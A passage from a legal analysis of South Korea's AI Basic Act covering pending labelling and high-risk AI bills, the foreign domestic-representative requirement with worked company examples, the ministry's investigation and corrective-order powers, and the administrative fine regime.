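The division of duties matters most from day to day in labelling. Under the transparency guideline, the company that serves the users is responsible for labels, but the ministry's guidance is not entirely consistent. Shin & Kim cite an example from the guideline on high-impact AI, about software that makes film actors look younger, in which both the developer of the technology and the company selling the service have transparency duties.

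A legal practitioner quoted by 조벼리 argues that giving the duty to model developers would be more efficient, because they have the technical means to insert an invisible watermark. The argument is persuasive for images and audio generated on the developer's own servers. It is weaker for downloadable models, because anyone who runs a copy may be able to turn the watermark off. The developer also cannot control what someone else's app displays.

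A bill that the opposition lawmaker Ahn Cheol-soo introduced on 26 July 2026 would split the task of labelling. Developers would apply machine-readable labels, and the companies that build services on their models would apply labels people can perceive. The bill was still in committee in late September.

The bill would require Google and OpenAI to mark output that reaches Korean users only through other companies' products. This might add little work, since Article 50 of the EU AI Act already requires generative AI providers to mark output in a machine-readable form. Small Korean app makers would no longer have to add watermarks themselves, but they would lose the option of an invisible label.

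Another bill, from Kim Woo-young of the ruling Democratic Party, would remove the labelling duty where AI only helps with simple edits, such as generating a background or correcting colours. A photo app that used AI to brighten the sky in a holiday picture, for example, would not have to label it. The exemption for backgrounds could be too broad, however, because placing a real person in front of a false background can mislead viewers.

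### Bills on high-risk models and agents

Other bills from the summer of 2026 would give foreign developers more duties. 안 reports that Kim Sung-won of the opposition People Power Party introduced one on 3 August that would let the state designate and manage AI models posing a serious risk to national security or public safety. Its sponsors think the current Act is inadequate against such models and the cyberattacks they enable.

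A power of this kind could cover a model that falls below 10²⁶ operations but is unusually good at breaking into computer systems. That would address a weakness of the computation threshold, which measures the computation used to train a model rather than what the model can do. It would also make it harder for developers to predict whether they are covered, because the answer would no longer depend only on operations they can count themselves, but also on what the government regards as a threat.

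A bill that Kim Hyun of the Democratic Party introduced on 25 June would require operators of AI agents to set the limits of an agent's authority in advance and manage the risks of connecting it to outside systems. If a foreign company's agent could book travel for Korean users, for example, the company would have to decide beforehand whether the agent may also pay.

Jeon Jong-deok of the Progressive Party has proposed extending the definition of high-impact AI to systems that significantly influence how employers assign jobs, allocate tasks and manage staff. This would settle one of the questions 강지원 raised and bring foreign suppliers of such systems under Article 34, even if the systems are not used for hiring.

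## The domestic representative: who must appoint one and what it does

Article 36 of the AI Basic Act requires certain foreign AI business operators to appoint a domestic representative, so that the science ministry has a contact in South Korea for a few defined matters. Both companies that train AI models and companies that build services on another firm's model may need one.

The AI Basic Act adopted the domestic representative system from earlier Korean laws with few changes. The Network Act, which regulates online services, introduced the system in March 2019, and 이수경 points out that the telecommunications and privacy laws have it too.

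### The four tests

For an operator with no address or business office in Korea, Article 29 of the enforcement decree sets four tests, and meeting any one of them is enough:

- Its revenue in the previous year was at least 1 trillion won.
- Its revenue from AI services in the previous year was at least 10 billion won.
- Its AI products or services had a daily average of at least 1 million users in Korea over the last three months of the previous year.
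- The ministry has fined it for disobeying a corrective order.

The first test is based on a company's total revenue, including revenue unrelated to AI. Suppose a foreign fashion retailer with revenue of 5 trillion won has no office in Korea but ships clothes there and puts a generative styling chatbot on its Korean website. It must appoint a representative, even if only a few hundred people use the chatbot.

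The second test applies to much smaller companies, since 10 billion won is only about 7 million US dollars. It is unclear how to apply it to a product that is only partly AI. A company that sells subscriptions to design software with a built-in AI drawing tool, for example, would have to decide how much of each subscription is AI revenue. A very large company can ignore this problem because it meets the first test anyway.

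The user test is based on the previous October, November and December. A chatbot that launches in February and has three million daily users in Korea by April does not meet it until the following January. A foreign developer whose model runs inside a popular Korean app presumably does not count the app's customers, because they receive the Korean company's service, not the developer's. But the developer's AI revenue includes whatever the Korean company pays for the model.

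The tests in the AI decree use the same figures as earlier tests under the Network Act, with "AI services" in place of online services. A 2019 Shin & Kim bulletin lists the Network Act tests, which were total revenue of 1 trillion won, revenue of 10 billion won from online services, and a daily average of 1 million users whose data the company stored. Jeon (2025), in *A Closer Look At Korea's Foundational AI Act*, calls the test on AI revenue a new addition, but it is new only relative to the tests in Korea's privacy law, which Jeon uses for comparison.

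### Which revenue counts, and at what exchange rate

The decree specifies users in Korea but does not limit either revenue test to Korean sales, so the natural reading is that both count worldwide revenue. The International Trade Administration describes the first test as "total revenue", and Park calls it "total annual turnover". These descriptions support this reading but do not settle it.

If worldwide revenue counts toward the second test, a company with 10 billion won of AI revenue must appoint a representative even if it has only a dozen customers in Korea. The company could argue that only Korean revenue should count, because the Act applies to foreign companies only where they affect Korea. This argument is weak because the same list mentions Korea for users but not for revenue. A cautious company should count its worldwide AI revenue.

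이수경 explains that a company converts its revenue into won at the average exchange rate for the previous year, or for its previous business year if it is a corporation. Because the thresholds are in won, their dollar value changes from year to year. Jeon put 1 trillion won at about $750 million in September 2025, while the International Trade Administration puts it at $662 million. Those figures imply rates of roughly 1,333 and 1,511 won to the dollar. Neither is necessarily the annual average that the decree uses, so a company close to a threshold should do its own conversion.

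### Three invented companies

Suppose each of these companies offers AI to people in Korea, has no office there and has never been fined under the Act.

| Company | Total revenue | AI-service revenue | Daily users in Korea, October to December | Must it appoint a representative? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Language-learning app | 60 billion won | 8 billion won | 1.2 million | Yes |
| Music generator | 45 billion won | 40 billion won | 2,000 | Yes, if worldwide revenue counts |
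| Accounting software maker | 700 million dollars | 3 million dollars | 40,000 | Depends on the exchange rate |

The language app falls short of both revenue tests but meets the user test. It averaged 0.9 million daily users in October, 1.2 million in November and 1.5 million in December, for an average of 1.2 million over the three months. The test uses that average, so the lower October figure does not exempt the company. If the monthly figures had been 0.7, 0.9 and 1.2 million, the average would have been about 0.93 million and the company would not have had to appoint a representative, even with more than a million daily users in December.

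The music generator described above earns 40 billion won from AI, but only 300 million won of that comes from Korea. It must appoint a representative if the test counts worldwide revenue, but not if the test counts only Korean revenue.

The accounting software maker sells in dollars, and its sales are the same every year. At an average of 1,333 won to the dollar, its revenue is 933 billion won, which is below the first threshold. At 1,511 won, its revenue is about 1.06 trillion won, and it must appoint a representative. It reaches the threshold at about 1,429 won. Its AI revenue is between 4 and 5 billion won at either rate, too low to meet the second test. The company therefore becomes subject to the duty because the won weakened, without any change in its business, and could be free of it a year later if the won recovers.

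### Why nobody can meet the fourth test yet

A company meets the fourth test only after the ministry finds a violation and issues a corrective order, the company disobeys the order, and the ministry fines it. No company can be fined this way during the grace period, which runs until at least 22 January 2027, so for now only the three size tests have any effect.

This matters mainly for small foreign companies, because the fourth test is the only one that can apply to them.

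Sources differ on how broad the test is. Park describes it as a history of administrative fines under the Act, which would include a fine for failing to tell users about AI. 이수경 ties it to Article 43(1)(3), the provision on disobeying orders, and Shin & Kim's *AI Basic Act Update* (2026) also refers to fines for violating corrective orders. The narrower reading is more likely to be right because 이수경 cites the exact provision.

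The older laws require small companies to appoint a representative much sooner. Under the Network Act of 2019, a request from the regulator for documents was enough to trigger the duty. Under the privacy law's decree, as translated in Prighter's *Scope of Those to Be Designated as Domestic Agents*, the regulator must ask for documents and then decide that the company needs a representative. Under the AI Basic Act, the duty applies to a small company only after it has ignored an order and been fined. A local contact is most useful at the beginning of a dispute, but by the time the Act requires one, the ministry has already failed to get the company to cooperate.

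### Foreign companies with a Korean subsidiary

Many of the best-known foreign AI companies have a subsidiary in Seoul. The hardest question about Article 36 is whether that gives them "an address or business office" in Korea.

Suppose a company in California runs a chatbot, and people in Korea agree to the company's terms and pay it directly. Its subsidiary in Seoul sells to business customers and deals with the press. The subsidiary has a Korean address but is legally a separate company.

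In ZDNet Korea's *국내 대리인 신고 '앤트로픽'뿐* (이나연, 2026), a ministry official gave the government's view that who actually operates the service matters more than whether the company has a Korean corporation. The official said that if the head office abroad runs the service, there is a "need" for a representative even where a Korean corporation exists, because the system is meant to connect the head office with the government.

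The ministry seems to have held this view before the Act took effect. On 17 September 2025 it announced that companies such as OpenAI and Google would have to appoint representatives (Asia Business Daily, *OpenAI and Google Must Appoint Local Representatives*). Later that month, the privacy regulator told both companies to use their Korean subsidiaries as their representatives under the privacy law, so they already had subsidiaries when the ministry made its announcement.

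The Act has no test for who operates the service. In the Californian case, though, the ministry's conclusion follows from the Act's wording, because the operator is the Californian company and the address in Seoul belongs to someone else.

The privacy law and the Telecommunications Business Act support this reading. Like the AI Basic Act, they require a representative only from companies without an address or business office in Korea, but they also require such a company to appoint its Korean subsidiary if it has one. That second rule would be pointless if owning a subsidiary already counted as having a Korean address.

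A company could reply that its subsidiary's office is, in substance, its own place of business, especially if the staff there sign contracts on its behalf. It could add that the AI Basic Act has no rule about choosing a subsidiary, so the other two laws are only indirect evidence. A court might accept this argument if the facts supported it, but the company would be telling the ministry that the Seoul premises are its own when inspectors might soon want to visit them.

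The ministry's view and the Act's wording come apart in other arrangements.

| Arrangement | The Act's wording | The ministry's view |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Parent runs the service; subsidiary only sells and advertises | Parent must appoint | Parent must appoint |
| Parent runs the service from abroad but has its own branch in Seoul | No duty | Unclear |
| Subsidiary runs the service on the parent's model | Subsidiary has no duty; parent may have one | Apparently no duty |

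A branch, unlike a subsidiary, is part of the foreign company, so a company with a branch in Seoul has a business office in Korea. Article 36 does not apply to it, even if engineers abroad run the whole service. The official spoke only about Korean corporations, and the ministry would have to disregard the words of the Act to extend the same reasoning to branches.

In the last arrangement, the subsidiary is the operator that deals with users, and it has a Korean address. But the parent may also be an operator, because it supplies the model to a separate company in Korea. If the parent is large enough, the Act's wording could require it to appoint a representative, although the ministry's focus on who runs the service suggests that the ministry would not insist on this.

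The ministry may settle some of this. 이나연 reports that the National Information Society Agency, which works under the ministry, has commissioned a study on who should have to appoint a representative, what the representative should do and how the decree and notifications should change.

### The three tasks

Article 36 gives the representative three tasks:

1. It submits the results of the safety measures for high-performance AI that Article 32 requires.
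2. It asks the ministry to confirm whether an AI system is high-impact, under Article 33.
3. It supports the company in carrying out the safeguards for high-impact AI under Article 34, which includes checking that the documents are up to date and accurate.

In the first two duties, the representative deals with the ministry on the company's behalf. The third involves more work. Suppose a foreign company supplies a Korean bank with AI for screening loans and retrains the model in June. The company must revise its risk management plan and its explanation of how the system reaches results, and the representative has to check that both documents describe the new version.

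이수경's conclusion that a representative is more than a place to send letters is true for companies with high-impact AI. A company without any can still meet the size tests, and its representative may never have anything to do. For example, a foreign video service with two million daily users in Korea must appoint a representative even if its only AI recommends films. It has no safety results to submit, because it has no high-performance AI, and no safeguards to support, because it has no high-impact AI. Its representative could ask the ministry to confirm that the recommendation system is not high-impact, but the company does not have to make that request.

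ITIF wants the government to drop the revenue and user thresholds and apply stricter oversight only to high-impact AI, whether the provider is foreign or Korean. This would spare the video service a pointless appointment, but a foreign developer with high-performance AI and no high-impact AI would have no representative to submit its safety results. A rule that covered companies with either kind of AI would fit the representative's three tasks better than the present thresholds or ITIF's proposal.

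### Choosing a representative and telling the ministry

The representative can be a person or a company, but it must have an address or business office in Korea. The Act does not require the representative to have any legal or technical training. A law firm, a subsidiary or a business that specialises in such work can serve as the representative.

The representative does not have to be Korean, according to material from the ministry's AI Basic Act Help Desk cited by 이수경. It does need to communicate well in Korean, because it may deal with users and has to give the authorities accurate documents.

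The company appoints the representative in writing and reports the appointment to the ministry in an official letter giving the representative's name, address, telephone number and email address. It must also publish these details on a website. A company with several representatives lists all of them in the letter and on the website. If the representative changes, the company must correct the report without delay.

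The rule on reporting a change of representative may have a weaker legal basis than the others. A reform bill from May 2026 would make such reports mandatory, which suggests that the Act does not already clearly require them.

A company that must appoint a domestic representative must also report the appointment to the ministry. If it appoints a law firm in Seoul but does not tell the ministry, it has not complied with Article 36. A company that appoints no one faces an administrative fine.

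### When the representative breaks the law

Under Article 36(3), if the representative violates the Act in connection with one of the three tasks, the law treats the violation as the company's own.

Suppose a law firm in Seoul represents a developer of high-performance AI and fails to submit the developer's safety results. The developer cannot defend itself by showing that it sent the firm the right documents on time, because the Act treats the firm's failure as the developer's own. The developer may be able to recover its losses from the firm under their contract.

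이수경 describes the rule as a way to stop companies from hiding behind their representatives. The rule also leaves the representative at little risk of action by the ministry. The duties in Articles 32 to 34 fall on AI business operators, and a law firm does not become an operator by representing one. If the firm does its work badly, it may lose the client, but the ministry has to pursue the company abroad.

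A foreign company therefore has good reason to decide carefully what its representative may do alone. Son, a reporter for the Korean outlet DigitalToday, quotes a ministry official as saying that companies are still working out details such as the representative's authority. The official said the companies worry less about penalties than about how complying with Korean law might affect their contracts and their position under international law.

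### What the representative does not do

The three tasks do not include transparency. The company itself remains responsible for telling users that a service runs on AI and for labelling its output. So if the law firm in the last example advertised the developer's chatbot without mentioning AI, Article 36(3) would not make the developer responsible.

The representative's listed duties also do not include handling complaints. Users can find the representative's telephone number on the company's website, but the Act does not require the representative to solve their problems or even reply. Users of high-impact AI are slightly better off, because the company's own safeguards should include a way for them to object. The representative must support those safeguards, but the company still decides the complaint. 이수경 suggests that the representative also helps users reach large foreign companies.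 It may do so in practice, but Article 36 gives users no right to that help.

The list also does not mention fact-finding investigations. Cooley writes that the representative will be legally responsible for responding to government inquiries, and Son includes regular contact with the ministry among its responsibilities. Both descriptions go further than the three tasks, which 이수경 says are the only ones. A representative may well answer the ministry's calls, as a sensible company would want, but Article 36 does not require it to produce internal records if the ministry demands them because it suspects a violation.

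This is a serious omission in a system meant to give the government a way to reach companies abroad. A local representative helps the ministry mainly when the company is already complying with the Act, such as by filing its safety results.

### The representative under the privacy law

Korea's privacy law, the Personal Information Protection Act, gives its domestic representatives more duties. Under Article 31-2, as translated in Prighter's *Designation of Domestic Agents*, the representative does the work of the company's privacy officer (including handling complaints), notifies people and the authorities of data leaks, and submits documents that the regulator requests.

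Someone who believes a foreign chatbot has stored their home address can therefore complain to the company's privacy representative, but the AI Basic Act does not require anyone in Korea to take a complaint that the chatbot's pictures lack the required labels.

The two laws do not always cover the same companies. Both have a test of 1 trillion won in total revenue, but the privacy law has no test for revenue from a particular kind of service, so the invented music generator, with 2,000 Korean users, might need a representative only under the AI law. The privacy law also counts people whose data the company stores rather than daily users. An app with 1.5 million Korean accounts, most of them abandoned, could therefore need a representative for privacy but not for AI.

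The biggest difference is that the privacy law requires a company with a Korean subsidiary to appoint that subsidiary as its representative. This rule took effect on 2 October 2025, and violations can bring fines of up to 20 million won. The Future of Privacy Forum gives an April 2025 date, which is when the government promulgated the rule.

The privacy regulator checked how companies were preparing before the change took effect. AliExpress, Temu, Airbnb, BYD and Oracle already used their Korean subsidiaries as representatives. Another sixteen companies, including Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, had subsidiaries but had named a law firm or another company, and the regulator recommended that they switch to their subsidiaries. They had until 2 April 2026. Son reports that OpenAI updated its Korean privacy policy one day before the deadline, and an official at the regulator later confirmed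 that OpenAI had appointed a representative.

Telecommunications law has a similar rule. CYRILLA's English text of the *Telecommunications Business Act* requires a foreign company that has established a Korean corporation, or has dominant influence over one, to choose such a corporation as its domestic representative.

The AI Basic Act leaves the choice open, so Google could lawfully name its Korean subsidiary for privacy and a law firm for AI. The May 2026 reform bill would give priority to subsidiaries under this Act too. This is sensible because the third task involves checking technical documents, and a subsidiary's staff can usually find the right engineer at head office more easily than an outside lawyer can. Anthropic, the only company to have completed both the appointment and the report by August 2026, chose its Korean subsidiary without any such rule.

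The AI Basic Act is stricter than the privacy law in one respect, because a company must report its representative's appointment to the ministry. Under the privacy law, a company names its representative in its privacy policy but does not have to report the appointment, which the regulator checks through its own investigations.

### Representatives under the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act sets out the duty to appoint a representative in Article 22 for high-risk systems and in Article 54 for general-purpose models. Article 54 has applied since August 2025, while Article 22 will apply only when the EU's rules on high-risk systems do.

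| | AI Basic Act | Korean privacy law | EU AI Act |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Does the duty depend on the company's size? | Mostly | Mostly | No |
| Must the company choose its local subsidiary? | No | Yes, if it has one | No |
| Must the representative give the regulator documents on request? | No | Yes | Yes |
| Must the company report the appointment to the regulator? | Yes | No | No general duty, but the regulator can ask to see the mandate |

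Park contrasts the EU's rule, which covers only providers, with Korea's, which covers both kinds of operator.

A provider from outside the EU must appoint its representative before it puts the system or model on the EU market. In Korea, the size tests depend on the previous year's figures, so a company that starts small may offer its service for years before it needs a representative.

The EU representative mainly ensures that the authorities can check the provider's compliance. It verifies that the provider has drawn up the technical documentation and keeps a copy for ten years. On a reasoned request, it must also give the authorities the information they need, which for a high-risk system can include automatically generated logs that the provider controls. The authorities can deal with the representative instead of the provider on any question of compliance. The Korean ministry has no comparable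 right to an answer from Korea's domestic representative about, for example, a chatbot's missing labels.

An EU representative also has duties to the authorities that may conflict with the interests of the provider it represents. If it has reason to think the provider is breaking the EU Act, it must end its mandate and tell the authorities why. The Korean representative must check that documents are accurate, but Article 36 does not require it to report the company if they are not.

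*Subject Roles in the EU AI Act* (Fabiano, 2025) lists authorised representatives among the six kinds of "operator" that the EU Act regulates. The representative of a provider of high-risk AI can therefore be fined for neglecting its own duties under Article 22. Article 36(3) of Korea's Act holds only the company responsible. This is simpler, but it gives a Seoul law firm acting as representative less reason to question what its client asks it to submit.

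## Investigations and corrective orders

Article 40 of the AI Basic Act lets the science ministry investigate AI business operators and order them to stop or correct violations. The provision was a late addition to the bill. Asia Business Daily's *'Investigation Authority to Minister of Science and ICT' Clause Processed* reports that the ministry added it at a subcommittee meeting in November 2024 and that the subcommittee dealt with it in one day.

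Start-ups disliked the investigation clause from the beginning, fearing that one report about a missing label could set off an investigation, and that a single investigation could cripple a small company. Asia Business Daily's *Government to Ease 'Fact-Finding Investigation' Clause in AI Basic Act* reports that the ministry responded in April 2025 by promising exceptions in the enforcement decree. Foreign companies had doubts too. Park notes that the Business Software Alliance (BSA), a trade association representing Microsoft, OpenAI and others, asked the ministry in October 2025 to clarify how the investigative powers would work.

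### What can start an investigation

The ministry can open a fact-finding investigation if it discovers or suspects a violation, or if it receives a report or complaint. Article 40 does not limit who may complain, so a competitor, a former employee or a rejected job applicant can do so. This is useful to "affected persons", who have few other rights under the Act. But a complaint does not oblige the ministry to act, because the Act provides only that it "may" investigate.

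Only some duties are covered:

- labelling AI output, under Article 31(2) and (3)
- taking safety measures for high-performance AI and submitting the results, under Article 32(1) and (2)
- the safeguards for high-impact AI, under Article 34(1)

Shin & Kim describe the same three groups. The list leaves out the duty to tell users in advance that a service runs on AI and the duty to appoint a domestic representative. The ministry can fine a company for breaching either duty without using Article 40, and it rarely needs special powers to detect a breach. An official can open an app to see whether it has a notice, and the ministry's files show whether a company has reported a representative.

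### What the ministry can demand and inspect

The ministry can require an operator to submit relevant material and, if necessary, send officials into the operator's offices to examine books, documents and other items. For a labelling complaint, officials might ask how the operator adds watermarks and when it last tested them. For high-impact AI, they would probably start with the records the operator must keep for five years.

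Investigations mainly follow a general statute, the Framework Act on Administrative Investigations. The ministry must normally give at least seven days' written notice, stating the purpose and scope of the investigation and what the company must provide. It can skip this notice if it believes the company would destroy evidence. Officials must carry identification and should normally visit in daylight or during business hours. The company can have a lawyer present.

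The same statute limits an investigation to what its purpose requires, so a demand for a model's weights would be hard to justify if the complaint were about a missing logo on a video. The ministry also cannot investigate a company again over the same matter without new evidence.

The consequences for a company that refuses to cooperate are less clear. Cooley lists refusing an inspection among the violations that carry a fine, but Article 43, which sets out the fines, does not include it. The ministry could argue that refusing violates the Act, order the company to cooperate and then fine it for disobeying the order. That argument seems to be untested. Refusing is also risky for a supplier of high-impact AI, because Article 34 requires it to keep documents proving that it took the safeguards. The ministry may conclude that a supplier took no safeguards if it doesn't produce those documents.

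### When the ministry may decline to investigate

The draft decree the ministry presented in September 2025 would let it skip an investigation if it already had sufficient evidence or if the complaint was unjust, according to Asia Business Daily. The exception for unjust complaints would cover, for example, a competitor that files the same baseless complaint every week.

The first exception helps the ministry more than the company. If a complainant submits an unlabeled, realistic AI-generated video and proof of where it came from, officials may have no reason to visit anyone. However, Article 40(3) bases a corrective order on the results of an investigation. The ministry would presumably treat its review of the video as an investigation, but a company that received such an order could dispute this.

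### What a corrective order can require

The ministry can issue a corrective order only after finding that the operator has violated the Act, but it does not have to find that anyone was harmed. It can order whatever measures are necessary to stop or correct the violation.

The law firm Cooley writes that the ministry can order a company to suspend a service that threatens safety, but DLA Piper's *Artificial Intelligence in South Korea* says the ministry can issue suspension or corrective orders "where necessary" and does not mention safety. The Act's text supports DLA Piper, since Article 40(3) requires a violation and has no separate condition about danger.

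But the text also refers to stopping the *violation*, which does not always require stopping the service. If a foreign image generator puts no labels on its pictures, an order to add them is enough when the company can do so within a week. If the company cannot or will not add them, the only way to end the violation may be to stop supplying pictures to users in Korea.

Korea's General Act on Public Administration also requires official measures to be proportionate and to go no further than necessary. The ministry can therefore suspend a whole service only if a milder order would not end the violation. It does not have to show a threat to safety, though such a threat would make a suspension easier to defend as proportionate.

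A different Korean law, the Framework Act on Intelligent Informatization, provides for an "emergency shutdown" of intelligent information services (Perez, 2026, *The Law of Stop*). Cooley's safety condition would fit that kind of power better than it fits Article 40.

Perez surveyed forty AI governance instruments from several jurisdictions and found that none fully specified when a system may restart after a stop. Article 40 does not specify this either. A careful order would therefore state what the company must show before it can resume the service.

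### Why the order matters most for safety and high-impact AI

The ministry cannot directly fine a company for breaching Article 32 or Article 34. If a developer never assessed the risks of its largest model, for example, the ministry would have to investigate, find a violation and order the developer to carry out the assessment. It could fine the developer only for disobeying that order. The labelling duties are enforced in the same way.

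Companies have a rather weak incentive to comply early, because one that waits for a corrective order and then obeys it pays no fine. An order can also clarify a vague duty by setting out what a particular company must change and by when. Article 34, for example, requires human oversight of high-impact AI but does not specify how many people a company needs or what they must be able to do.

This is harder for the safety duties, because the notification on how to carry them out may still be a draft. In August 2026 the BSA asked the ministry to put it on hold until the reform of the Act was complete. 이나연 reports that a working group began drafting amendments in September. Without a final notification, the ministry could still act against a developer that had done nothing, but it would struggle to show that a developer had assessed its risks incorrectly.

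### A hiring tool that nobody supervises

Suppose a Canadian company with no office in Korea sells hiring software online to Korean employers. The company is too small to need a domestic representative. Its software scores each application and emails a rejection to anyone below a cutoff. A woman in Daejeon applies for a job at 2 a.m., receives a rejection four minutes later and complains to the science ministry.

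The ministry first has to decide whether Article 34 applies. Its guideline treats fully automated hiring as high-impact AI, so this software qualifies. On the ministry's reading, the Canadian company is the operator and the Korean employer is only a user.

The ministry then writes to the company and asks for:

- its assessment of whether the software is high-impact
- its risk management plan
- its explanation of how the software reaches a score
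- the name of the person responsible for oversight
- the records that support its answers

이's advice to companies includes similar questions, such as whether they can trace the reasons for a decision and whether the system is biased against particular groups.

The company replies that employers are free to overrule the software, but admits that none of its own staff monitor the results and that the software has no button for pausing rejections. The ministry concludes that the company violated Article 34(1) by not providing human oversight.

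Before the Ministry of Science and ICT issues a corrective order, the Administrative Procedures Act generally requires it to tell the company what it plans to order and why, and to allow at least ten days for a response.

The order might give the company 60 days to add a pause function, assign trained staff to monitor the software and start keeping records. It might also require the company to stop sending automatic rejections in Korea in the meantime. A ban on the whole product would be hard to justify, because employers could safely keep using the scores if their own recruiters made the decisions.

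The company could also comply with the order in a simpler way. If recruiters actually review every application before rejecting anyone, the software is no longer high-impact under the guideline.

Article 40 lets the ministry order a company to correct its conduct, but the order does not give a rejected job applicant the job or compensation. The applicant would have to pursue their own claim elsewhere.

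### Getting documents from a company with no Korean office

The ministry can mail its demand to Canada but cannot then conduct its own inspection there. Mutual legal assistance treaties are unlikely to help because they mostly cover criminal cases, and a breach of Article 34 is not a crime. A domestic representative would not have to produce the documents either.

Officials can collect some evidence without the company's help by testing the software and checking the company's website for the details that suppliers of high-impact AI must publish. If the website doesn't name anyone responsible for oversight, the ministry can use that omission as evidence.

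A Korean business in the supply chain may also have useful documents. Article 40 lets the ministry demand material from operators, so if a reseller in Seoul sold the software, the ministry could demand the reseller's contracts and technical material, because the reseller is an operator too. The employer probably has the best evidence, such as the scores and the rejection emails, but the ministry could only request it, because under the ministry's own guideline the employer is not an operator. The guideline spares employers the duties of an operator, but it also makes this kind of investigation harder.

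If the ministry cannot deliver an order to a foreign company, the Administrative Procedures Act allows it to publish a notice instead, and the order normally takes effect 14 days later. A company therefore cannot avoid an order by ignoring its mail, although making it comply is harder than notifying it.

### How a company can challenge an order

A foreign company has the same three routes as a Korean one.

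| Route | Who decides | Usual time limit |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Objection | The science ministry | 30 days from receiving the order |
| Administrative appeal | Central Administrative Appeals Commission | 90 days from learning of the order |
| Lawsuit to cancel the order | Administrative court | 90 days from learning of the order |

The company does not have to try the first two before it sues. If it files an objection, the 90 days run from the day it receives the ministry's answer.

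None of these steps automatically suspends the order. The company has to ask for a suspension, which a court can grant if it is urgently needed to prevent damage that would be hard to repair. A company ordered to withdraw its only product from Korea would have a much better chance of getting one than a company ordered to name a supervisor.

The Canadian company would probably fail if it argued that its software is not high-impact, because the Act's definition mentions hiring and is, if anything, broader than the guideline. It might do better to challenge the details of the order. If the order required one of the measures that the ministry can only recommend under Article 34(2), and the company had another effective way to supervise the software, a court might find that the ministry had exceeded its authority. The company could also win if the ministry had not given it notice or a chance to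 respond.

### Investigations in the first year

The ministry has said it will make little use of these powers at first. In October 2025 the science minister, Bae Kyung-hoon, told the National Assembly that start-ups felt significant pressure over investigations and that the government was considering a grace period, Asia Business Daily reported. The day before the Act took effect, the ministry said it would investigate only in exceptional cases involving deaths, human rights violations or national damage, according to Digital Today's *South Korea to enforce AI Framework Act requiring watermarking of AI-generated content*.

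Shin & Kim say that the grace period of at least one year covers corrective orders as well as investigations and fines. That makes sense, because an order depends on an investigation's findings. But in exceptional cases the ministry could presumably still issue an order, even if it did not fine a company for disobeying it.

The exceptions are loosely worded. A fatal accident involving a self-driving car would clearly qualify. One unexplained rejection by the Canadian company's software probably would not, but evidence that the software systematically rejected women might count as a human rights violation. "National damage" could mean anything from a power cut to a large financial loss. The policy is only the ministry's statement of how it will use its discretion. Because Article 40 is already in force, the ministry could change the policy without going back to the National Assembly.

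No investigation or corrective order under the Act appears to have become public by early December 2026. There may still have been some, since Article 40 does not require the ministry to announce them. Companies have contacted the ministry mostly to ask questions. Its support desk had received 461 online enquiries by late September, 212 of them about the transparency duties, according to 조벼리.

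## Which violations are fined, and how much

Article 43(1) of the AI Basic Act lets the science ministry impose an administrative fine for three violations:

1. An operator does not tell users in advance that a product or service runs on generative or high-impact AI, as Article 31(1) requires.
2. A foreign operator that needs a domestic representative under Article 36(1) does not appoint one.
3. An operator disobeys an order under Article 40(3) to stop or correct a violation.

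The maximum fine is 30 million won in each case. The Korean law firm BKL lists the same three grounds. Cooley adds refusing an inspection, which is not one of the three, though it can be fined under Korea's privacy law.

The privacy law may soon become stricter on this point. The Korea Herald's *Penalties for obstructing personal data breach probes, stronger sanctions for collusion* (2026) describes a bill that would impose surcharges on companies that hide, destroy or falsify material during a data breach investigation. The bill would also reward people who report such conduct and provide evidence of it.

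### Direct fines and fines after an order

The first ground for a fine concerns the advance notice, not the label on AI output. Some English summaries conflate the two, which makes the Act look stricter than it is.

If a foreign company's image generator does not tell people that it uses AI before they start using it, the ministry can fine the company at once. If the pictures have no watermark or other label, the ministry must first issue a corrective order, and it can fine the company only if the company disobeys. The same applies if the company uses an invisible watermark but omits the short notice that must accompany it, because that notice is part of the labelling duty.

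| Duty | Can the ministry fine a breach directly? | Can it fine a company that disobeys an order? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Advance notice, Article 31(1) | Yes | Not needed |
| Labels on output, Article 31(2) and (3) | No | Yes |
| Safety measures and submission of results, Article 32 | No | Yes |
| Checking whether AI is high-impact, Article 33 | No | Unclear |
| Safeguards for high-impact AI, Article 34(1) | No | Yes |
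| Impact assessment, Article 35 | No | No |
| Appointing a representative, Article 36(1) | Yes | Not needed |
| Reporting the appointment to the ministry, Article 36(1) | Probably not | Unclear |
| Cooperating with an investigation, Article 40 | No | Unclear |

According to Shin & Kim, failing to carry out the Article 33 check or to provide the Article 34 safeguards can lead to a corrective order. But skipping the check is not one of the violations that can start an investigation, so the ministry could presumably order a company to carry it out only if it discovered the omission while investigating something else.

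Article 43(1) mentions only the failure to appoint a representative, so a company that appointed one but did not report it has a good argument that the ministry cannot fine it. The company would have to produce a signed appointment letter, and one dated after the ministry's first warning would not help much.

The two duties that carry a direct fine are easy to check. It takes judgement to decide whether a bank's AI supplier has arranged enough human oversight, so it seems fair to tell the supplier what is missing before fining it. Giving notice first also fits the Korean government's manual for drafting legislation, which describes penalties as a supplementary measure and a last resort for making a law effective.

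### The amount for each violation

Article 43 sets the maximum fine, and Annex 2 of the enforcement decree sets the amounts the ministry applies up to that maximum. According to one lawyer, 이수경, the annex sets a fine of 20 million won for failing to appoint a representative, regardless of how many times the company has committed the violation. 이수경 gives no amounts for the other two grounds.

Korean decrees usually set a lower fine for a first violation and raise it for each repeat, but this one sets a flat amount. 이수경 therefore warns companies not to expect a light penalty for a first violation, since the fine is close to the maximum from the start, at two-thirds of it. The drawback for the ministry is that a company that ignores the first fine pays no more for the second.

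Schedules of this kind also typically let the agency cut a fine by up to half if the violation was minor or the company has already corrected it. They also tend to let the agency raise a fine by up to half in serious cases, but never above the maximum in the statute. If Annex 2 follows that pattern, the fine for a missing representative could range from 10 million to 30 million won. Such schedules normally count an earlier violation only if the agency fined the company for the same type of violation within a set period.

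The Act does not specify how to count violations. A company whose chatbot fails to give notice to two million people has presumably committed one violation, because separate fines for each person could total 60 trillion won. A company that omits the notice from three different apps might face three fines.

Fines for different violations add up. Suppose a large foreign company gives no notice, appoints no representative and then disobeys three orders, one each on labels, safety measures and safeguards for high-impact AI. If it were fined 20 million won for the missing representative and the maximum for each of the other four violations, it would owe 140 million won, a little under 100,000 US dollars.

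### How the ministry imposes a fine

The procedure comes from the Act on the Regulation of Violations of Public Order, which, as Kim Hyun-Hee, Kang Mun-Soo and Na Chae-Joon (2017) explain in *A Legislative Model for a Rational Administrative Fine System*, is Korea's general law on imposing and collecting administrative fines. It has these steps:

1. The ministry notifies the company of the violation and the intended fine, and gives it at least ten days to respond.
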